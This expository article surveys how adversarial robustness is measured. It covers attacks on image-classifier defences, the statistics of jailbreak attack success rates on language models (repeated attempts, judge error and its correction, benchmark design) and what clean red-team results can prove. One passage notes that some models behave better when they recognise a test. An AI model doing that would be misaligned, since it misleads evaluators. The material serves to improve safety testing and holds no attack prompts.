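AutoAttack's estimate of robustness can be far off for an unusual model, as happened in 2024 with a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The defence makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures.

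They then strengthened a PGD attack in stages:

- With 500 steps and no other changes, PGD lowered accuracy to 54.0%.
- They replaced the defence's unusual rule for combining predictions with a simple average, attacked this altered copy, and tried the resulting pictures on the original. Accuracy fell to 32.6%.
- Averaging the gradient over many random runs of the model lowered it to 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss brought it to 11.3%.

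With a second adaptive attack included, the final figure was 10.9%, far below the ordinary 95% interval around the AutoAttack result (about 52% to 71%). RobustBench would have excluded this defence because of its randomness, but a developer who just downloads AutoAttack may not know about that rule. Stronger adaptive testing has also overturned many reported defence results for language models.

Attacks can also contain mistakes that make a model look less robust than it is. In the first version of their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues ran several attack stages and measured each perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the final perturbations could be ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the bug. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked pictures and tested them against the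 original defence with a separate program. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the model's true robustness only if every attacked picture obeys the limit, which is easy to check once the pictures are saved.

### Planting a harmful input

When an attack finds nothing, a tester normally can't tell whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by altering the defended model so that a harmful input certainly exists. For each test picture, they proceed as follows:

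1. They create many slightly perturbed copies of the picture, usually 999, that lie inside the size limit. They create one more copy exactly at the limit.
2. They run all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer and record the internal values there.
3. They train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one category and the copy at the limit in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, they skip the picture.
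4. They run the developers' original attack on the altered model. The copy at the limit is a permitted perturbation that changes the decision, so a good attack should find it or another like it.
5. They also try a similar number of random perturbations. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show anything.

The rest of the network stays the same, so whatever hindered the attack on the original model will probably hinder it on the modified model too. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. For defences that try to detect and reject attacked pictures, the planted input must also escape detection. A second version of the test reverses this condition to expose attacks that ignore the detector.

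Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. One scored 0.04, meaning that the attack found a harmful input for only 4% of the pictures, although every picture had one. The evaluation code had left part of the network in a mode where its behaviour changed during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, the score rose to 1.0, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%.

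The other two evaluations passed the test, but they were also flawed. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move pictures away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't catch this mistake because the altered model always starts with the right answer. The other evaluation was of a defence trained with a method called feature scattering. Random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of its altered pictures, so a weak attack could also pass the test.

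An attack must therefore pass the test for the evaluation to be trustworthy, but passing is not enough on its own. An attack that fails the test can't support a claim that the defence is strong, though its failure doesn't show that the defence is weak. For four of the thirteen defences, even the improved attacks that broke the model failed the test, scoring below 95%, so stronger attacks may exist. When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, it scored 60%, which would have been a clear warning before anyone designed a new attack.

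### Perturbation size, effort and agreement

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the size of the perturbation it is allowed to make. Success should never fall as the limit rises, and it should reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker can then replace the picture with one from another category. If each pixel can change by half of its full range, the attacker can already turn every picture the same plain grey, so a model that still does better than guessing suggests that the attack is broken.

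This plot mainly reveals serious faults. For example, attacks without a size limit worked on the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere and produced recognisable images of the target category, but standard attacks still missed most of the images that could fool it within the much smaller limit it was meant to withstand.

Testers can also plot an attack's success rate against computing effort. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the result doesn't change. Gradient attacks on common image sets usually stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradient access may need more than 100,000 queries. But a flat curve shows only that running the same attack longer won't help. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the gradient attack PGD often levelled off too early at every step size they tried.

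Changing where an attack starts can reveal failures that adding more steps doesn't. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) replaced random starting directions with directions adapted to the model and changed how the attack discards pictures during the search. Accuracy under a basic gradient attack fell by about 1 point for three defended models. For a fourth, the feature-scattering model, it fell from 55.0% to 36.7%, close to AutoAttack's 36.6%.

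Comparing attacks that work in different ways is often more revealing. Croce and Hein's results for three defences show the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that each model still labelled correctly:

| Attack | Adversarial training (2018) | Feature scattering (2019) | k-winners-take-all (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD variant, usual loss | 44.8 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| PGD variant, scale-free loss | 44.3 | 37.3 | 32.3 |
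| Smallest perturbation | 44.8 | 38.5 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 53.1 | 59.1 | 20.4 |
| All four combined | 44.0 | 36.6 | 18.5 |
| Developers' original figure | 47.0 | 60.6 | 52.4 |

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked pictures. For the model trained this way, the three gradient attacks give similar results. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does worse, as expected of an attack with less information. For k-winners-take-all, which uses an unusual step inside the network, Square Attack is the strongest. Carlini and colleagues treat this pattern as strong evidence of gradient masking. The warning was justified, since RobustBench now lists that model at 7.4%, while the adversarially trained model from 2018 is still at 44.0%.

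Agreement between attacks means little if they are nearly identical. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and an older method that differs from it mainly in lacking a random start. Agreement between attacks with separate designs is more reassuring. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a new attack called BETA performed as well as AutoAttack on leading RobustBench models.

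A weak attack can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested defended models on the same 1,000 photographs with 100-step PGD and with AutoAttack. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. One model led another by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack.

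Automatic checks can look for known faults while an attack runs. Earlier studies gave conflicting results on whether larger neural networks are more robust, and Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that failed attacks were the reason. They measured errors at increasing perturbation sizes, checked PGD with a tool that detects known failures, and repeated the test with AutoAttack. Larger networks were more robust in their experiments, and the tool found no fault in the attacks. This makes the result more credible than one from PGD alone, but the tool can't detect a kind of failure that nobody has described yet.

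### Is there a number for the remaining error?

None of these diagnostics gives an error bar, but the leaderboard's history offers a rough substitute by showing how much later attacks lowered AutoAttack's results. Of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 list, 16 have a best-known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. The difference is less than 0.4 points for 12 of these, and 2.2, 3.1, 7.1 and 11.1 points for the other four. Of those four, only the two with the largest differences carry RobustBench's automatic warning that AutoAttack may be unreliable.

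We cannot conclude that AutoAttack is accurate to within half a point for most models, because perhaps nobody has tried a specially designed attack on many of the leaderboard's entries. Developers now also design defences with AutoAttack in mind, so it may be less accurate on new models than on older ones. The leaderboard's entry rules also exclude the models on which AutoAttack is most likely to fail.

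Zimmermann and colleagues' results can be used to estimate a different kind of probability, the chance that an evaluation is flawed even though it passed their test. The test caught 11 of 13 flawed evaluations. Suppose it always passes sound evaluations and that 80% of new evaluations are flawed. About 38% of those that pass would then still be flawed. If only half of new evaluations are flawed, the figure drops to 13%. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows the true share and the thirteen defences were not a random sample. They also don't measure how many points a flawed evaluation is off.

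Setting a firm limit on the error requires a proof that no harmful input exists for some share of the test pictures. RobustBench lists one model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so no attack could lower its score on these pictures by more than 0.4 points. But that model labels only 45% of unaltered pictures correctly. The leaderboard lists no such proof for the first-ranked model. Its score of 73.7% has a sampling error of about 0.9 points in either direction, and no one knows how much further a better attack would lower it.

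## When do attack success rates on language models mean what they seem to?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier's label is wrong, which a program can check. A language model writes free text, so someone has to judge whether a response is harmful, and an attacker can repeat a prompt until the model answers differently. An attack success rate therefore depends on the judge and the number of attempts as well as the model. Most published rates concern jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a response the model would normally refuse to give.

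### The quantity behind the percentage

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. In their example, a research team measures a success rate of 65% for its new jailbreaking method and 40% for an existing one. The new method succeeded more often in that experiment, but anyone who concludes that it is the better method is treating both percentages as estimates of more general quantities, and those quantities have to be comparable. A medical researcher can't show that a new drug works better by comparing two-year survival with the drug to three-year survival without it, however many patients take part.

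For an attack success rate, a threat model defines the quantity. It specifies the success criteria (which responses count as harmful), the distribution of goals (which harmful requests attackers make, and how often) and the conditions (such as the attacker's access, resources and number of attempts). With one attempt per goal, the quantity is

$$\alpha = P_{g\sim D}\big[s(L(g),g)=1\big],$$

where $g$ is a harmful request drawn from the distribution $D$, $L(g)$ is the model's response to the attack, and $s$ is 1 if the response meets the success criteria. Testers use a judge as a substitute for $s$ and a list of test prompts as a substitute for $D$.

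Two attack success rates are comparable if the quantities they are meant to measure are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its quantity. A confidence interval doesn't show whether either condition is met. These conditions apply only to comparisons, so a single harmful response still proves that the system can produce one.

The choice of prompts alone can make a measurement invalid. One large study used 160 "harmful" prompts and reported that its attacks worked best on requests about political activities, with success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against the OpenAI policy that the study cited. They found that answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

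### One attempt or fifty

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually counts goals, and many researchers count a goal as achieved if at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, so either figure can describe the same attack on the same model.

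A published comparison on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The researchers collected 392 responses per request for the new method and selected the most promising one for the judge, but collected only one response per request for the older method. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries would be 98%, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

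Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker succeeds by repeating a request. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its answers set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies did not use identical judges of success, so the 5-point difference is uncertain, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%. A new method tested with many attempts should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

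Repeating requests also raises the success rate at ordinary settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 model. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, at the default setting of a popular program for running models, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once according to their strictest judge for that test. One of the researchers, reading the responses informally, put the figure at about 42%.

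The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attack methods. In another of their experiments, one method had a success rate of 64% and the other 32%. When they gave both methods up to five responses per request, the first method's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

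Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that requiring a prompt to succeed on more than one attempt can lower the attack success rate by up to 30 percentage points. This stricter rate is useful for judging how reliable an attack is, but a developer who wants to know whether a determined attacker will eventually get a harmful answer needs the rate for at least one success.

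Many attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often report the success rate for the best one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that other settings succeeded on prompts that the best one missed. A developer who fixes only the failures found with the best setting would leave the model vulnerable to attacks on those prompts.

### Prompts that differ in difficulty

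The formula for repeated attempts needs the success probability of an individual prompt. Putting the average over all prompts into it gives the wrong answer if some prompts are easier than others. In each row of this table, the average chance of success per attempt is 2%:

| Chance per attempt for 100 prompts | At least one success in 50 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every prompt | 64% | almost 100% |
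| 19.1% for 10 prompts, 0.1% for 90 | 14% | 67% |
| 20% for 10 prompts, 0% for 90 | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for 2 prompts, 0% for 98 | 2% | 2% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, variation in difficulty between prompts always lowers the success rate over many attempts, because extra attempts add little for prompts that succeed easily and nothing for prompts that never succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 100 harmful requests and Llama 2 models. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings that control how the model chooses its words, and later added two settings with more randomness. For the larger model, the one-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance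 of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and 49 attempts were often enough for such a request to succeed at least once. For a single attempt, the settings mostly did not make the model more vulnerable, contrary to the earlier study's conclusion.

Testers can rarely run thousands of attempts per prompt, so they have to extrapolate. One method is to estimate each prompt's success rate separately and put it into the formula, but this tends to give too low a figure. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of failing in all of the first 100 attempts. The tester would then predict that it never succeeds, although it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

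Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the prompts' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate the curve's two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from all the prompts together. If $A_n$ is the measured success rate within $n$ attempts, the predicted rate for a larger number $N$ is

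$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how many prompts have success probabilities close to zero (it is not the success probability in the threat model). If 60% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. If all the prompts were equally difficult, more than 99.9% would.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 points for the prompt-by-prompt method. One attack method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. However, they predict the success rate as scored by the judge, including any mistakes the judge makes.

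### Disagreement between judges

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attack methods on three small open models and used three judges to evaluate the responses. The first, a keyword judge, counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B, which scored whether a response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

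One attack method had a success rate of 96.0% according to the keyword judge, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight methods with the first two judges but last with Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of its responses and found that 31 only restated the request. Qwen3 was not always the strictest judge, since it gave another method 37.3% and the classifier gave it 0%. The researchers did not check the judges against independent human labels, so the disagreement alone doesn't show how often each judge was wrong.

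False alarms distort the success rate much more when each prompt is tried many times. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If these errors are independent, about 39% of prompts will appear to succeed within 50 attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 5%, about 92% will. In the test with 100 responses per request, the measured success rate was 100% with the keyword judge, and some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent.

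A judge's high agreement with humans, which researchers often cite as evidence that it is reliable, may not carry over to responses produced under attack. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses from four models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, common automatic judges did little better than chance. Accuracy also depended on which model produced the responses. For plain harmful requests, one judge was right on 45% of a Llama model's responses and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

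These figures exaggerate how bad judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged. That excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The figures still show that flagged responses need checking. Combining several judges did not solve this, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Collecting several flagged responses per request, instead of stopping at the first, made it more likely that at least one was truly harmful.

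### Correcting the rate

Testers can correct for a judge's errors if they know how often it makes them. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it doesn't flag. The observed rate is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\times\text{true} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true}).$$

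Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of 1,000 responses as harmful. The corrected rate is $0.07/0.85$, or about 8.2%. Of the 120 flagged responses, about 74 are harmful and 46 are false alarms. Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most responses are harmless.

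The tester has to estimate both error rates from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard error of the corrected rate as

$$SE=\frac{1}{q_1+q_0-1}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}.$$

Here $r$ is the observed rate in $n$ judged responses, and $\theta$ is the corrected rate. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is estimated from $m_1$ responses labelled harmful, and its specificity, $q_0$, from $m_0$ responses labelled harmless.

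In the example, a simple 95% interval around the observed 12% runs from 10% to 14%, which excludes the corrected rate. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the corrected interval would run from 5.9% to 10.6%. If they are estimated from 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled responses, it runs from 3.0% to 13.5%. Lee and colleagues also recommend an adjustment for small samples, which moves it to between 1.5% and 12.8%. Without that adjustment, having the judge evaluate a million responses instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error only from 5.2 points to 4.6. With 1,000 responses, using the same 200 labels on about five harmless responses for every harmful one would reduce it to about 4.4 points.

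It would be even better to have the people label 200 randomly chosen responses from the test itself, which would give a margin of about 3.8 points without an automatic judge. For a true rate of 8%, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 94% each to beat the same number of human labels, even if it evaluates unlimited responses. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a set of human preferences, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels, although one was on an easier set. An automatic judge is more useful if testers can reuse the same labelled set for many tests, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

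This correction applies to individual responses. If an attack counts as successful when at least one of 50 attempts works, the tester needs the judge's error rates for the whole set of 50, because a single false alarm is enough to count the set as a success.

### When the judge errs more on one model

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. For one system, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84%, so the measured rate averages 46%. For the other, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%, so the measured rate averages 60%, a 14-point difference that comes entirely from the judge.

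They also cite published tests. In one, two judges often misclassified a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another test from the same study, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% and 36%, so at least one of these comparisons must be misleading.

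Testers therefore need labelled responses from each model, and from each attack method if they are comparing methods. Correcting both rates with the same average sensitivity and specificity would enlarge the 14-point difference instead of removing it.

### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate differences between systems from differences in how people test them. MLCommons is a consortium that develops shared tests for AI. The paper describes a paired design with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. Testers send each request to a system in plain form and again with jailbreaks applied, using the same generation settings and the same judge. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack.

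In the first results, for eight open models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. An earlier version of the benchmark had reported a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against interpreting the smaller gap as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

The benchmark also has written rules for choosing systems, to prevent testers from favouring particular models. One rule excludes any model used to help create the attacks, since those attacks may work unusually well on it. The team discovered too late that one tested model should have been excluded under this rule. They kept it in the results, disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

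The judge remains the weakest part. It missed 16.4% of the harmful responses in a human-labelled set and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own responses, because even a perfectly safe system would then have an unsafe rate of 37.9%, and the measured rate was only 18.65%. The standard correction turns that rate into −42%. The labelled set probably contained a larger share of confusing responses than the benchmark. For plain requests about violent crime, the judge flagged only 1.56% of responses (3 out of 192), so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 1.6%. Correcting the published rates would require labels from the benchmark's own responses.

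Subtracting the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests from the rate under attack removes false alarms only if they are equally common in both conditions. They probably aren't, because jailbreaks often produce stories, code or other unusual formats that are harder to judge. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. The results don't show whether this happened because the models recognised the jailbreaks, because they misinterpreted them, or because the judge misinterpreted their responses.

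Maple and colleagues also grade each system by dividing its unsafe rate by a reference system's, partly to reduce the effect of errors common to both. But division doesn't cancel false alarms. If the true rates are 8% for a system and 2% for the reference, the true ratio is 4. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for both, the measured rates are 11.8% and 6.7%, and the ratio falls to 1.8. On the benchmark's scale, that would raise the system's grade from "Poor" to "Fair".

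They describe this first version as a design study, a trial run to find which parts of the process add the most variation. Human labels appeared to vary more with the system that wrote the response than with the person labelling it, so the next labelled set should include responses from more systems. For now, they advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

### Tracking one system with a flawed test

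A developer could accept all these problems and still argue that a flawed test is good enough for tracking one system, as long as the test never changes. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still shows whether someone is gaining weight. For a judge with constant sensitivity and specificity, this argument is correct:

$$\text{observed change}=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times\text{true change}.$$

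If a judge has values of 0.90 and 0.95, the measured attack success rate changes on average in the same direction as the true rate and by 85% as much. This holds however much the true rate changes. Lee and colleagues found that the standard correction also remains valid when the true rate changes, whereas several alternatives become biased.

Even an unchanged judge's error rates can shift, because they also depend on the responses it grades. Suppose an update leaves the true attack success rate at 8%, but the model now adds long explanations to its refusals, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The observed rate rises from 11.8% to 16.4%, although the model is no less robust. An update could also double the true rate to 16% while making harmful answers harder to recognise. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.45 and specificity stayed at 0.95, the observed rate would be 11.4%,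 slightly below the original 11.8%.

A fixed list of prompts can also lose its value if developers include it in the training data, even by accident, because the model may improve on those prompts without becoming safer on others. Chouldechova and colleagues use this kind of contamination to show that repeating a procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Repetition isn't necessary either, since a tester comparing toxic language in English and French needs one definition of toxicity but different test materials.

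An attack success rate that allows many attempts per prompt can hide real changes, even with a perfect judge. If every prompt's chance of success per attempt falls from 10% to 5%, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in 50 attempts falls only from 99.5% to 92.3%, while the one-attempt rate halves.

The argument for a fixed test is therefore strongest when the update is small and barely changes how the model writes, the prompts stay out of training, and the judge's version doesn't change. To check whether the judge's error rates have stayed the same, the developer can have people label a random sample of responses from each new version of the model, including responses the judge marked harmless. A sample of only flagged responses would reveal new false alarms but not the harmful answers the judge had started to miss.

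## How much does a test with no failures prove?

When a model passes every test, the ordinary formula for the standard error gives zero, as if the model could never fail. To find out what the result allows, suppose that the model fails each test with probability $p$ and that the tests are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ tests is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

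$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 520 tests without a failure, the upper limit is 0.57%, or about 5,700 failures in a million uses. The result is also compatible with a true failure rate of zero.

This limit is one-sided. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, so it extends to 0.71%. If one of the 520 tests had failed, the one-sided limit would be about 0.9%, and the tester would need about 820 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.57%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned doctors in 1983 not to treat zero observed complications as zero risk, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*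 (2026) describes similar work in drug safety and reliability engineering. By the same rule, a developer who wants to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses needs about three million tests with no failures.

### The evidential ceiling

An upper limit doesn't show how much a clean result should change anyone's opinion of a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an elevated failure rate $p_u$. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate $p_s$, which Kaur usually sets at half of $p_u$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

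$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

The new odds of the elevated rate are the earlier odds multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. With no failures in 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now put the probability of the elevated rate at 44% instead of 50%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same test result would lower it from 50% to 7%.

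Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed list of prompts, no result is better evidence of safety than a clean one, so $\Lambda_0$ sets the ceiling in that direction. Solving for $n$ gives the number of tests needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor $\tau$:

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{\ln(1-p_s)-\ln(1-p_u)}\;\approx\;\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{p_u-p_s}.$$

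The last column of this table uses $\tau=0.1$, a tenfold reduction in the odds:

| Elevated failure rate | Chance that 520 tests find no failure | Tests needed to reduce that chance to 5% | Clean tests needed for a tenfold reduction in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

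If the number of tests is limited, there is a failure rate below which a clean result can't shift the odds by the chosen factor. In Kaur's example, the limit is 100,000 prompts, and a clean result would not halve the odds for rates below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. This boundary depends on Kaur's choices. A limit of a million prompts would make it ten times lower, and comparing the elevated rate with zero instead of with half that rate would also halve it. The rule of three gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate both above and below the boundary.

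The factor $\tau$ should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. The odds then have to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean tests for an elevated rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

Kaur also calculates that, with 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The arithmetic is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure here is also evidence of safety. The tester would expect about five failures at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one. If the higher rate is always twice the lower, a single failure in 520 tests favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

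### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

The same calculation works for a red-teaming campaign, in which people or programs keep changing their prompts in response to the model's answers. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the campaign produces a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it produces one from an acceptably safe model. A campaign that produces no harmful answer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$.

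If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, one failed campaign reduces the odds ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to achieve the same reduction if the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. If $q_0$ is 85% instead, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds less than eightfold, because the campaign usually succeeds against safe models too. If both probabilities are 90%, a failed campaign provides no evidence, so an attack's success rate alone doesn't show how much its failure would prove.

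Kaur chose these probabilities as illustrations and did not measure them. One of the paper's table captions overstates the contrast as two orders of magnitude. A failed campaign of the better kind carries 3.17 bits of evidence, where one bit halves the odds, and one of the worse kind carries 0.58, a ratio of about five.

To estimate $q_1$, testers can run the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The estimate will be too high for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. $q_0$ is even harder to estimate, but an upper limit is enough for a cautious calculation.

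### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites, including AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench (400) and StrongREJECT (313). The audit used only the suites' sizes and assumed failure rates, with no new tests of models.

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, so a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing any one of them without a failure. None is large enough to bring that chance below 5% for a model with a 0.1% failure rate. Such a model would have a 73% chance of completing StrongREJECT without a failure, and a 12% chance of completing even the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions.

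Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a test with AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference, and a test with the largest suite has a 59% chance. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. If the rates are 8% and 4%, half of the suites are large enough to reach 80%.

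The suites don't all measure the same thing. The smallest, XSTest, uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too often, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. We can learn little from a perfect score on either about how often a model gives harmful answers. The audit is therefore most useful as a guide to what a test of a given size could establish.

### When tests are not independent

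All these figures assume independent tests. Prompts that share a template are not independent, which makes a test with no failures more likely at any given failure rate. If the 520 prompts came from 52 templates and the model always treated all ten versions alike, there would be only 52 independent results, and the upper limit would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%. With a correlation of 0.1 within templates, the design effect is 1.9 and the limit is roughly 1.1%. Kaur recommends using a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates, rather than putting the reduced sample size into the exact formula.

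A test with no failures makes this problem harder to solve, because testers can't use it to estimate the correlation between failures. They have to estimate that from earlier tests or from other models.

An adaptive campaign, in which each prompt is based on the previous answer, also counts as one test, however many prompts it includes. If an expert sends 100 prompts this way, repeating the test means starting again with another expert or random seed. Treating the prompts as 100 independent tests would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

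Collecting several responses to each prompt causes similar confusion. Anthropic reported in 2023 that for four of 328 prompts, its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic collected five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out the failure rate per response.

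### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

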